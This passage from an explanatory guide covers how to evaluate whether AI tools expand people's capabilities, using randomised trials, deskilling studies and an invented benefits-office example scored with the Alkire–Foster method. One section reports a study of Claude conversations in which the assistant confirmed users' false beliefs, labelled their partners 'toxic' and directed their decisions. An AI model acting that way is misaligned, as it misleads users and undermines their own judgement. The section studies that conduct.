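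The measures are most useful before launch, for comparing versions of a product on a list of tasks that affected people have already chosen. The city could check which letters simulated residents can send with each version, how often they choose the wrong letter, and whether extra menu items help or hinder them. It should then repeat the test with real residents, because the calculations are only as accurate as the model of how people behave. The results should name the tasks, because a total in bits would not show whether the new option was an appeal or a greeting.

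So far the evidence comes from small grids, a video game and programming exercises, where the researchers could define or record everything that counted as an outcome. A housing office is harder to model. In the assistant's software, the last state might be "letter sent", and two versions that reach it would get the same score. Whether the office accepts a dictated letter, and whether Rosa can dictate it without her relatives listening, would affect the score only if somebody had thought to include them.

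## Showing that the AI system caused the change

Suppose the city surveyed residents who cannot read, once before it launched Rosa's assistant and again a year later, and the share who could deal with an official letter rose from 40 to 65 per cent. The vendor could not fairly credit the assistant with the whole 25-point rise, because the housing office began to telephone tenants before each deadline during the same year, and some of them would have improved even without the assistant.

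### What would have happened anyway

The first figure, 40 per cent, is the baseline. The counterfactual is what the figure would be today if the city had never launched the assistant. Nobody can observe it, so the assessor must estimate it from people who didn't have the assistant. If the city launched the assistant in only half of its districts, and the share in the other half rose from 40 to 55 per cent, then the telephone calls and other common causes probably account for 15 points and the assistant for 10.

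That subtraction works only if the two halves would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. A before-and-after survey with no comparison group is weaker still, because it can't separate the assistant's effect from everything else that happened that year. It will also overstate the benefit if people sign up when their affairs are at their worst, since many of them would have recovered anyway.

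Usage logs don't record what would have happened without the assistant. A log may show that the assistant read out 10,000 letters, but Rosa's sister and other relatives might have read 9,000 of them anyway. Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve this, because the people who take up an assistant are probably already more confident with phones.

A randomised trial removes most of these problems. If 1,000 residents sign up and the city can serve 500, it can allocate the places by lottery. The two groups should then be alike on average, including in ways nobody measured. The assessor compares everyone who won a place with everyone who didn't, including winners who never opened the assistant. This intention-to-treat analysis suits a public service because the city is also responsible for the people who gave up.

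A city that plans to give everyone the assistant can introduce it district by district, in an order drawn by lot. In this staggered introduction, the districts still waiting serve as the comparison. The method is fair and relatively cheap, but the comparison ends once the last district joins, which may be too early to detect effects that take years to appear, such as the loss of a skill.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) is an example of good design. The trial took place in 12 schools in Sierra Leone from October to December 2025 and enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms. It randomly assigned half of the classrooms to use Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini, in half of their lessons. Teachers in both groups had the same training, so training could not explain a difference between the groups. Google sells the product, but an outside organisation,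 Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

Pupils in the Gemini classrooms gained 0.258 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) more than pupils in the other classrooms. A gain of this size would move a pupil from the middle of the year group to about the 60th percentile. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49, partly because the trial had only 48 classrooms and pupils in the same classroom share a teacher.

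Google and Fab AI also report a larger effect, 0.38, for the 69 per cent of pupils who reached the intended 12 hours of use. This estimate attributes the whole gain to those pupils, so it is probably too high, because a pupil with 11 hours is likely to have learned something too. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists 1,637 pupils at the final test and 1,423 with data from both rounds. Missing pupils bias the result little if the two groups lost similar ones, but an assessor should always check whether they did.

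### With the system, without it and by choice

A trial can be well designed and still measure the wrong thing. Most trials of AI tools compare people who are using the tool with people who aren't, which tests assisted performance. To learn about capabilities, an assessor also has to take the tool away and measure unassisted performance. Against a comparison group, the possible results are:

| With the system | Without it afterwards | What has probably happened |
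|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | The person has learned something |
| Better | No different | She has a new option for as long as the system lasts |
| Better | Worse | She has a new option and has come to depend on it |
| No different | Worse | She has lost something and gained nothing |

Rosa could not read before the assistant arrived, so she has no reading skill to lose, but a neighbour who could already read simple letters with difficulty has some.

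The assessor also needs to know whether people can choose not to use the system. A resident who prefers the advice desk has a real choice only if its staff still answer in time. To find out, the city would have to follow people who declined the assistant and see whether they met their deadlines. Experiments on skills rarely help here, because the researchers decide who gets the AI.

### Better practice and worse tests

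A trial in a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023 shows how much pupils' performance with AI can differ from their performance without it. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial included nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms and covered about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with GPT Tutor, which gave hints but withheld the answers. All three groups then took a test without AI.

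| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with textbooks | Test score, compared with textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | No different |

The practice figures come from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) suggests that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch". A school that looked only at practice results would have bought either product. The tutor version was designed well enough to avoid the harm, but pupils who used it ended up no better at mathematics than those who used a textbook, despite doing much better in practice.

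In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop after 10 to 15 minutes. In their first experiment, 354 American adults worked on fractions, and some had an AI assistant for the first 12 problems. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for people who had worked alone. They also skipped 20 per cent, compared with 11 per cent, although there was no penalty for wrong answers.

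Part of that gap came from a mistake in the design. The researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. This rule excluded 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so more weak solvers remained in the AI group. Liu and colleagues noticed this and ran a second experiment with 667 people, using a short test beforehand to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71 per cent against 77), and chance could explain the remaining difference in skipping. An assessor who wants to drop participants should base that decision on something measured before launch.

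In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. This fits the Turkish result, but people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less able or less interested to begin with. The groups had similar scores beforehand on three easy problems, but that test is too short to rule this out.

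In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to all of them, and gave half of them an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, though the paper gives the difference as 17 per cent. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code.

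The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, because some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. On average, this result is close to the last row of the table above, although everyone with AI finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. Results also differed widely within the AI group. Four participants who had the AI write everything took 19.5 minutes and scored 39 per cent, while seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. This suggests that asking only about concepts may be a better way to use an assistant, but the groups are too small to establish it.

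In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of the comparison group used AI even though they were supposed to work without it. Stricter instructions reduced this only to about 25 per cent, and the researchers had to change platforms and check screen recordings. A city would have the same problem testing any assistant that residents can replace with a free one on their own phones. The trial would then compare the city's product with other AI, which may be useful, but it would not show what people can do without AI.

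The models in these three studies (GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-4o) are no longer current, but a stronger model would not have given better answers in two of them. Liu and colleagues gave their assistant the correct solutions in advance, and Shen and Tamkin's could already write correct code. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with AI agents, which do the work without waiting for questions. A more serious limit is that both studies tested participants within minutes of their using the AI, so neither shows whether the loss would last or whether a week of practice would repair it.

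### Colonoscopy on the days without AI

Doctors with decades of practice may differ from pupils and beginners. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 specialists in four Polish clinics, who had 27.6 years of experience on average. At the end of 2021, the clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. The AI was active only on some days. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

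The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. If the AI caused this drop, patients who never had an AI-assisted examination were worse off because their doctors had got used to working with AI.

But this was an observational study, and other explanations remain:

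- The patients changed. Those in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. The drop survived an adjustment for age and sex, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.
- The clinics were busier. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Hurried doctors find less, and the study has no record of how long they spent looking.
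- The clinics with the highest rates fell furthest. Some of their early success may have been luck that did not last.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a review by a Stanford specialist, adds that the paper does not make clear whether the patients who had no AI in the second period were chosen at random. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. A study by Okumura and colleagues provides contrary evidence, and a commentary on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring.

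If the effect is real, a lapse of attention seems more likely than a loss of skill, given how experienced the doctors were and how quickly the effect appeared. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI. The difference matters for the remedy because a clinic may be able to restore attention much faster than it could retrain a specialist.

The study also shows why the choice of comparison matters. After AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients with it and 22.4 per cent without, an apparent benefit of nearly three points. But the rate with AI was about three points lower than the 28.4 per cent recorded before anyone used it, though this difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have overstated the benefit of AI because doctors who had got used to it also treated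 the comparison group. Zhou thinks nobody can tell without examining each trial's design. An assessor can avoid this problem by recording the baseline before anyone uses the system.

### Trials in schools, clinics and small businesses

The World Bank collected the randomised evidence on AI tutoring from China, Ghana, Nigeria, Türkiye and the United States. Thirty sessions raised learning by 0.12 standard deviations on average. Individual results ranged from a gain of 0.55 to a small loss. The Bank warns that the published average may be too high because there are few studies and most are small pilots.

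*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the better results, from a test of six weeks of English lessons with Microsoft's Copilot in Nigeria. Pupils' overall gain was 0.31 standard deviations, but the test included questions about AI and digital skills, which they would almost certainly have learned from using a chatbot for six weeks. The gain was 0.23 for English alone and 0.21 on the ordinary end-of-term examination. The examination result is the most persuasive because nobody designed that examination with the chatbot in mind.

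Researchers studying AI in health care often don't measure whether patients benefit. Only 0.2 per cent of the articles on the subject that the World Bank examined measured effects on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The Bank describes a clinical trial in Kenya in which a language model sent alerts and feedback to health workers. The workers kept better records and followed guidelines on drugs and doses more closely, but their patients did not do significantly better. An assessor who had measured only the record-keeping would have reported a success.

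Eye screening has stronger evidence. In Bangladesh, clinics with AI screened 39.5 per cent more patients a day for diabetic retinopathy. In Rwanda, patients were 30.1 per cent more likely to follow up a referral when AI graded their scans than when they had to wait for a human grader. The speed of the result may have mattered more than its accuracy. Both results are close to a gain in capability, because more people could find out that their sight was at risk and act on it, and because patients had no screening skill of their own to lose.

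It is harder to benefit from advice than from a scan, because the person has to judge the advice. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, describes a five-month trial of an AI adviser with 640 Kenyan business owners. The published version reports no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed.

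Similarly, in the Sierra Leone trial, pupils who started out stronger in mathematics gained more from Gemini. Researchers can detect such a pattern only if they record each person's starting level. Even people who work in the field may struggle to judge advice. In a Nigerian study, health workers found an AI's feedback helpful but could not reliably tell good advice from bad.

An average can hide a gain. IANS's *India reaps AI gains but job risks loom* (2026) reports that after small farmers in Telangana received AI weather forecasts, some raised their spending by up to a third and others made net savings of up to $560. Farmers who expect good rain may plant more, while those who expect a poor season may hold back, so average spending might barely move even though everyone could plan better. When a system gives people a wider choice, the assessor should expect them to make different choices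 from one another, and should ask what they were able to decide as well as what they did.

### What 1.5 million conversations can show

Trials are slow and small, and companies already have enormous logs. In Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, researchers from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Language models did the classifying, so that staff did not have to read private chats. They looked for conversations that could disempower the user in one of three ways:

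- Reality distortion: the AI could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming that the neighbours are spying on her.
- Value judgement distortion: she hands over moral judgements, such as whether she is a good person.
- Action distortion: she hands over decisions and actions that express her values, such as what to write to her partner.

Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three, occurring in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Milder cases were much more frequent in some areas. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software.

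The researchers also looked for signs that potential harm had become actual harm, such as a user who regretted sending a message the AI had written. They found such signs for reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations and for action distortion in 0.018 per cent. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people who regret something may never come back to tell the chatbot. The classifier could also be wrong. Its ratings were within one severity level of human raters' more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so confusing "moderate" with "severe" still counts as being within one level.

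Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential. This supports Sen's suspicion of satisfaction scores, but it may also mean that some people like being told what to do.

The study provides little evidence about lost capabilities because, by its own definition, it measures "outcomes, not capacities". Suppose two men ask Claude to write an apology to their wives and both send it unchanged. One could have written it himself but was in a hurry. The other has used AI for every difficult message for two years and no longer knows how to begin. The transcripts look the same. The researchers saw one conversation at a time, so they could not have followed either man over the two years, and no transcript shows what he would have written alone. Without Claude, he might also have asked a friend and sent the same words. To find out what either man can still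 do, somebody would have to ask him to write a message without help.

### Does a lost skill matter if the tool is always there?

Suppose the city does test people and finds that some residents who used to manage simple letters can no longer do so without the assistant, but with it can handle far harder letters than before. It isn't obvious that these residents have lost a capability.

Sen's definition gives some support to the view that they haven't. A capability is a real option, and people's options have always depended on things outside their heads. A short-sighted person can drive because she has glasses. Sharma and colleagues do not count it as disempowerment when someone who has GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. Dependence on a tool may also replace a worse dependence. Before she had the assistant, Rosa had to show her sister every letter about her rent arrears, and she may well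 feel freer with a machine.

One reply is that some skills are useful beyond the task at hand. The Kenyan owners and Nigerian health workers needed judgement to use AI advice well, and Shen and Tamkin argue that programmers need to understand code to catch an AI's errors. If a person's ability to check the tool fades, her performance with it is less secure than it looks. Sharma and colleagues accept a version of this reply, counting the loss of a skill as disempowering when people need it to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. People often need to understand a landlord's letter for these purposes, but rarely need to find north by the stars.

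People may also value a skill for itself. A man who taught himself to read at fifty loses something if he can no longer read, even if all his letters still get answered.

The other reply is that "always there" is a strong assumption. The assistant may be free this year and cost €15 a month the next, and a resident who has lost the old skill would find it hard to refuse. The city may end the contract after an election. The vendor may go out of business or stop its product from discussing legal letters. The product can also change without its users having a say. During the trial in Sierra Leone, Google replaced one Gemini model with another after six weeks. The new model may well have been better, but neither the pupils nor their teachers chose it. The World Bank warns that the concentration of advanced AI in a few companies creates "dependency risks" and wants countries to keep their systems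 compatible with several providers.

Rosa's sister is probably unavailable more often than the assistant, but her illness affects only Rosa, while an outage affects all the assistant's users at once. If 4,000 residents get six letters a year each, a week's outage leaves about 460 letters unread. An advice desk that can take 40 extra people a day would need more than two working weeks to catch up, and some deadlines would pass. If the city has closed the desk, the letters stay unread until the assistant is working again.

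Even a reliable provider has a kind of power over people who cannot do without it. In London and Heidari's account, described earlier, a party dominates someone if its hold over their circumstances lets it get the choice it wants from them. A provider that could raise the price or change the terms at will comes close to this, even if it never does.

A lost skill therefore reduces what a person can count on, and how much depends on her fallback. A resident who has the assistant, a staffed desk and a contract that fixes the price for five years has lost little by forgetting how to read a simple letter, unless she valued reading, but a resident who has only the assistant has lost a good deal, even in a year when it never fails. The assessor should report assisted and unassisted performance separately, because a single figure would hide this difference. The city could also test the fallback directly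 by asking a few hundred volunteers to go without the assistant for a week and recording how many letters they deal with and how.

As new users arrive, the assessment should repeat its test of what people can do without the AI system. An adult who stops practising a skill may relearn it quickly, but someone who grows up with the system may never acquire it. A baseline taken from the first generation of users would then no longer describe what people could do without the system.

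### People who never use the system

An ordinary trial can give a completely wrong answer about people outside it. Imagine a district with 1,000 residents who cannot read, of whom 600 can deal with their letters, mostly by way of the advice desk. The city draws lots, gives 500 of them the assistant and closes the desk to save money. A similar district keeps its desk and gets no assistant. A year later the figures are:

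| Group | Residents | Can deal with their letters |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, desk closed | 500 | 400 (80%) |
| No assistant, desk closed | 500 | 200 (40%) |
| Other district, desk open | 1,000 | 600 (60%) |

The trial inside the first district was run honestly and shows a gain of 40 points, yet 600 of the district's 1,000 residents can deal with their letters, the same number as before. The assistant raised the share who can do so by 20 points in one half, and closing the desk lowered it by 20 points in the other. The comparison group no longer showed what would have happened without the system, because the launch had affected that group too.

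To test whether the assistant caused a change, assessors can randomly choose which districts get it and survey everyone in all the districts, whether or not they use it. This requires many districts, because any two could differ for reasons unrelated to the assistant. A small town may not have enough, in which case assessors should at least compare it with similar towns and record the opening hours of every service counter before and after the assistant is introduced.

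Competition for something scarce has the same effect. The World Bank reports that a Chilean tool that advises students on their college applications helped 44 per cent more of them go to college and raised placements in higher-ranked programmes by 20 per cent. If the number of places in the best programmes is fixed, some advised students took places that would otherwise have gone to applicants without the advice. The gains might still be worthwhile, for instance if the advised students came from poorer families, but a study of the tool's users can't show who lost a place.

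Job applicants have even less say. A firm might give software that ranks applications to half of its recruiters and find that they fill posts faster. The applicants it ranks low don't use the software and may not know it exists. To learn what happens to them, an assessor could randomly choose the vacancies for which the software ranks applications, have staff rank them for the rest, and follow every applicant. The results should include how many applicants got an interview, how many of those who didn't could find out why, and how many abandoned the form. However, if every employer in the region buys the same software, an applicant rejected by one may be rejected by all of them, and a trial at a single firm won't detect this.

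AI also affects people who are mentioned in a conversation but don't take part in it. Sharma and colleagues found chats in which Claude called someone's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on the user's account, and told the user what to do about the relationship. The partner or relative appears in the log only as the user describes them, and can't rate Claude's response.

An assessor therefore needs a list of people that does not come from the system. For the assistant, the housing office can use its list of addresses for all the tenants it writes to. A sample from that list could include Rosa, her neighbour who gave up after two attempts, and people who used to go to the desk and have not contacted the office since the desk closed.

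## Adding up the results and reaching a verdict: a worked assessment

A city that has followed the steps so far may find that the system has brought both gains and losses. For example, more people may understand their letters while fewer can reach a member of staff, or people with smartphones may gain while people without them lose. To decide whether to keep the system, the city needs a way to add up the results and a rule for which losses are unacceptable however large the gains.

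### The Alkire–Foster method

The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster designed their method to measure poverty. Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, start from a list of dimensions, which for an assessor would be the chosen capabilities. The method then has five steps:

1. Set a threshold for each dimension and record whether each person falls below it.
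2. Give each dimension a weight.
3. For each person, add up the weights of everything she lacks.
4. Choose a cut-off, k. A person counts as poor if her total is at least k.
5. Calculate H, the share of people who are poor, and A, the average share of the dimensions (by weight) that poor people lack.

The final measure multiplies the two:

M0 = H × A

M0 is 0 if nobody is poor and 1 if everybody lacks every capability. If someone who was already poor lost another capability, H would not change, but A would rise and so would M0.

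The method uses only which side of a threshold each person is on. It therefore works with answers such as "easily", "with difficulty" and "not at all", which are often all a survey about capabilities can provide. But M0 does not measure how far below the threshold people are. If the threshold is a call back within a week, a wait of three weeks counts the same as a wait of three months. Alkire and Foster also offer versions that measure depth, but these require quantities measured in units such as days or euros.

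The choice of k greatly affects how many people count as poor. Alkire and Robles (2016), in *Measuring Multidimensional Poverty*, applied several cut-offs to ten indicators for 5.2 billion people in 101 countries. When they counted anyone deprived on at least one indicator, 75 per cent of people were poor, and in 14 countries the figure was at least 99.5 per cent. Counting only people deprived on every indicator would leave out a destitute person who happened to be healthy.

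The global Multidimensional Poverty Index uses this method with k set at a third of the total weight. According to UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026), 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in 108 countries are poor by this standard, and the number has risen for the first time since the index began in 2010. Most of the index's indicators, such as nutrition and electricity, describe functionings or resources. An assessor can use the same arithmetic for capabilities if the survey includes questions about them.

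Alkire and Foster suggest that M0 can be read as a measure of "unfreedom", and they connect it to Pattanaik and Xu's rules for counting options. Like those rules, M0 handles near-duplicates badly. If a city listed "can lodge a claim" and "can fill in the claim form" as separate capabilities, M0 would count almost the same failure twice.

### Why the Human Development Index is no help here

The Human Development Index (HDI) is much better known, but it measures countries. According to UNDP's *Human Development Index (HDI)*, the index combines life expectancy, years of schooling and the logarithm of national income per head. UNDP converts each to a common scale and takes the geometric mean of the three scores (the cube root of their product). UNDP warns that the index does not reflect inequality or poverty.

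UNDP reports that the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 per year before 2020. But the index can't show whether a particular AI system expands people's options. Suppose an AI assistant helped a city's residents claim €10 million in benefits they were owed. The HDI would stay the same, because the payments would transfer money between residents without changing average income.

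### An invented trial at a benefits office

The following case and its figures are invented. A city wants to replace the telephone line for benefit claimants with an AI assistant that works through an app and a website. It randomly picks half of 2,000 claimants to keep the telephone line and gives the other half the assistant. The line stops taking calls from claimants who get the assistant. During the trial, the city also halves the line's staff so that the remaining callers don't get unusually short queues.

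With claimants' help, the city has chosen four capabilities, given them equal weights and set a threshold for each:

- Lodge a claim: submit a complete claim within a week.
- Understand a decision: find out what the office decided and why.
- Challenge a decision: lodge an appeal before the deadline.
- Reach a person: speak to a member of staff within two working days.

After six months, interviewers who don't work for the vendor ask all 2,000 people about these options and check some of the answers with practical tasks. A dashboard, which lists the results without adding them up, looks like this:

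| Capability | Lack it, telephone (of 1,000) | Lack it, AI assistant (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Lodge a claim | 300 | 180 |
| Understand a decision | 350 | 200 |
| Challenge a decision | 250 | 240 |
| Reach a person | 100 | 280 |

The assistant does better on three rows and worse on one. The total number of deprivations has fallen from 1,000 to 900, as the vendor will probably point out, but the dashboard can't show whether the problems in different rows belong to the same people. Alkire and Robles found that 13.6 per cent of people in their data lived in a household short of schooling and 14.5 per cent in one with a child out of school, but only 5 per cent had both problems, which nobody could have worked out from the other two figures.

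The city can, because it asked each claimant about all four capabilities:

| Capabilities a claimant lacks | Telephone | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 700 |
| One | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 200 | 100 |
| Three | 200 | 100 |
| All four | 0 | 100 |

A hundred people in the AI group can't do any of the four things, while everyone in the telephone group can do at least one. The table covers only four capabilities, so it is short enough to publish in full, and the city should publish it whatever else it calculates.

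### The cut-off reverses the result

A claimant can be badly served without being poor, so "underserved" is a better word here for someone who lacks at least k capabilities. At k = 2, 400 people in the telephone group are underserved, so H is 40 per cent. Half of them lack two of the four capabilities and half lack three, so A is 0.625. M0 is therefore 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.250. The other results follow in the same way:

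| Cut-off | M0, telephone | M0, AI assistant | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 0.40 × 0.625 = 0.250 | 0.30 × 0.750 = 0.225 | −0.025 (−0.055 to 0.005) |
| k = 3 | 0.20 × 0.750 = 0.150 | 0.20 × 0.875 = 0.175 | +0.025 (−0.004 to 0.054) |
| k = 4 | 0 | 0.10 × 1 = 0.100 | +0.100 (0.081 to 0.119) |

A lower M0 is better, so the assistant has the better score at k = 2 and the worse score at k = 3. People's lives are the same in both rows, but the stricter cut-off leaves out those who lack exactly two capabilities, and the assistant's success came largely from reducing their number.

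*Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis* (Alkire, Foster and colleagues, 2015) gives the formula for the intervals. Each group's M0 has a standard error, which describes how much the figure would vary between random samples. At k = 2 the two standard errors are 0.0100 and 0.0114. For two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 0.0152 here, and the 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 times that far on either side of the difference. The intervals for k = 2 and k = 3 both include zero, so chance could explain either difference.

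The assistant had two large, clear effects, but M0 looks almost flat because they offset each other. At k = 2, the share of underserved claimants fell by ten percentage points (interval 6 to 14), while the share who lack all four capabilities rose by ten points (interval 8 to 12).

Some comparisons hold at every value of k. Alkire and Foster used 2004 data on the income, health, health insurance and schooling of 45,884 American adults, and found that M0 was highest for Hispanic people, lower for African Americans and lowest for white people at every possible k. When a result holds at every reasonable k, people don't need to agree on which one is right. The city's result doesn't hold at every reasonable k, so M0 can't settle the matter.

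The weights can also reverse the verdict. Suppose the city counts everyone who lacks anything, varies the weight on reaching a person and divides the rest equally among the other three capabilities. With 25 per cent of the weight on reaching a person, M0 is 0.250 for the telephone and 0.225 for the assistant. The two are equal when the weight reaches about 34 per cent. At 50 per cent, the telephone is clearly ahead, with a lower M0 of 0.200 against 0.243 for the assistant. Many claimants could reasonably give reaching a person 34 per cent of the weight. An assessor who reports this break-even weight lets readers challenge the choice of weights.

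### Who gained and who lost

M0 can be divided by group, because the figure for everybody is the average of the groups' figures, weighted by size. Before the trial, the city had listed claimants without a smartphone as a group to check, and it arranged the draw so that each half of the trial included 200 of them. At k = 2 the results are:

| Group | Underserved, telephone | Underserved, AI assistant | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
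|---|---|---|---|
| No smartphone (200 in each half) | 120 (60%) | 150 (75%) | +15 (6 to 24) |
| Smartphone (800 in each half) | 280 (35%) | 150 (19%) | −16 (−21 to −12) |

M0 rises from 0.375 to 0.650 among people without a smartphone and falls from 0.219 to 0.119 among those who have one. Chance does not explain either change well. Ninety of the 100 people who lack all four capabilities have no smartphone.

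If the city extended the service to all its 40,000 claimants and the rates stayed the same, about 5,200 fewer people with smartphones would be underserved, but about 1,200 more people without smartphones would be. A press release could truthfully report only the net change, which is 4,000 fewer underserved claimants.

These group rates can't prove that the assistant meets London and Heidari's conditions for each individual. Although 130 fewer smartphone owners are underserved, the assistant might have helped 130 people and harmed nobody, or helped 160 and harmed 30. To find out which, the city would have to ask the same people about their options before and after the change.

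### What a risk-based evaluation would have concluded

Suppose the city had also carried out a risk-based evaluation before the trial. A competent one might have looked like this:

| Possible harm | Likelihood | Severity | Safeguard | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice about a claim | Medium | Medium | Staff decide every claim and check a sample of answers each week | Low |
| Leak of personal data | Low | High | Encryption, and deletion after 30 days | Medium |
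| Worse answers in minority languages | Medium | High | Tests in five languages before launch | Medium |
| Claimants without a smartphone can't use it | Medium | Medium | Free computers in public libraries | Low |

The verdict would be to go ahead and review the system after a year. The table was prepared carefully, and the evaluation identified the group that would lose most. But the evaluation rested on the assumption that library computers would solve the problem, and the procedure did not require anyone to check. A claimant may live far from a library, or may not want to type her medical history in a room full of people. These are conversion factors, and the city measured their combined effect only when it asked claimants what they could do.

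The evaluation also has no row for the 350 people in every thousand who can't understand a decision when they use the telephone line, because the assistant didn't cause that problem. The verdict would therefore have left out the assistant's biggest achievement, which was reducing that number to 200.

The capability results also have gaps. They can miss rare disasters. If none of the 1,000 people in the AI group suffered a data leak, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, which would be 120 people among 40,000 claimants. Claimants may also have followed wrong advice without noticing and told the interviewer that all was well. And the four capabilities don't cover whether the assistant treats people fairly or keeps their information private. It would therefore be unwise for the city to treat either assessment as a substitute for the other.

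### A rule for the decision

The city needs a rule that combines the two, and it should adopt the rule before it sees any results. One sensible version has three stages, in this order:

1. Harm limits. The system must stay within the limits from the risk-based evaluation. It must not deprive more people in any listed group of something the law guarantees them, and gains for other people can't make up for such a violation.
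2. Thresholds. The city must show that the share of underserved people has not risen by more than five points in any listed group, and that no more people than before lack every capability.
3. Gains. If the system has passed both stages, the city considers whether the improvement is large enough to justify the cost, and whether a simpler service would do as well.

Suppose the law guarantees every claimant a way to challenge a decision. Across the whole trial, the number of claimants who can't do so has fallen from 250 to 240. But it has risen from 70 to 130 among the 200 people without a smartphone, and fallen from 180 to 110 among the other 800. An office that added the two groups together would record a net gain of ten. Under the rule, the assistant fails the harm limits, because claimants who can't appeal don't benefit when others gain the ability to.

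It would also fail on the thresholds. The share of underserved people without a smartphone rose by 15 points, three times the margin, and 100 people lack all four capabilities. The city therefore shouldn't replace the telephone line with the assistant.

Someone could object that the rule favours the existing service, which already leaves 250 people in every thousand unable to challenge a decision, and that it blocks a change that would help far more people than it would harm. The first objection is justified, and the city should repair the appeals process whatever it decides about the assistant. But the telephone service's failings don't justify making somebody else worse off. The second objection would be hard to answer if the city could only choose between the telephone and the assistant, because refusing the assistant would leave thousands of people underserved when it could have helped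 them. But a failed stage is also a reason to change the design, and here there is an obvious change to make.

The five-point margin is also open to dispute. Some margin is needed because most systems would otherwise fail through ordinary variation between samples, but a large one could let the city call a serious loss acceptable. Five points among 8,000 claimants without a smartphone is 400 people, and the council should see that number before it votes for the margin.

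### Keeping the telephone line and measuring again

The obvious change is to offer both services. Every claimant keeps the telephone line, the assistant displays the line's number and can transfer a conversation to a member of staff, and the office accepts appeals by telephone. If people without a smartphone did as well as with the telephone alone, and everyone else did as well as with the assistant, 270 people in every thousand would be underserved, fewer than with either service on its own.

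This is only a forecast, because the trial never tested the two together. As people move to the assistant, a finance department may notice that calls have fallen and cut the staff by more than the fall. Staff may start telling callers to use the app. The city should therefore run another trial, with the telephone alone in one half and both services in the other, and measure:

- all four capabilities again, with separate results for people without a smartphone
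- waiting times on the telephone line and the number of staff who answer it
- whether people who use the assistant could still lodge a claim if it were unavailable
- errors and data leaks in the new transfers between the assistant and staff.

The second trial needs more people without a smartphone. With 200 in each half and a rate of about 60 per cent, the interval for the difference extends almost ten points either way. Even if the two rates were identical in the trial, the city couldn't rule out a rise of nine points, so it couldn't show that the service met the five-point margin. Interviewing four times as many people, 800 in each half, would halve the interval to just under five points either way, which is barely enough if the observed rates are equal.

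The city could reduce the cost by interviewing fewer smartphone owners. The first trial found a large effect for them, so a smaller sample would probably be enough to confirm that the effect had lasted.

### Who should set the weights and the cut-off

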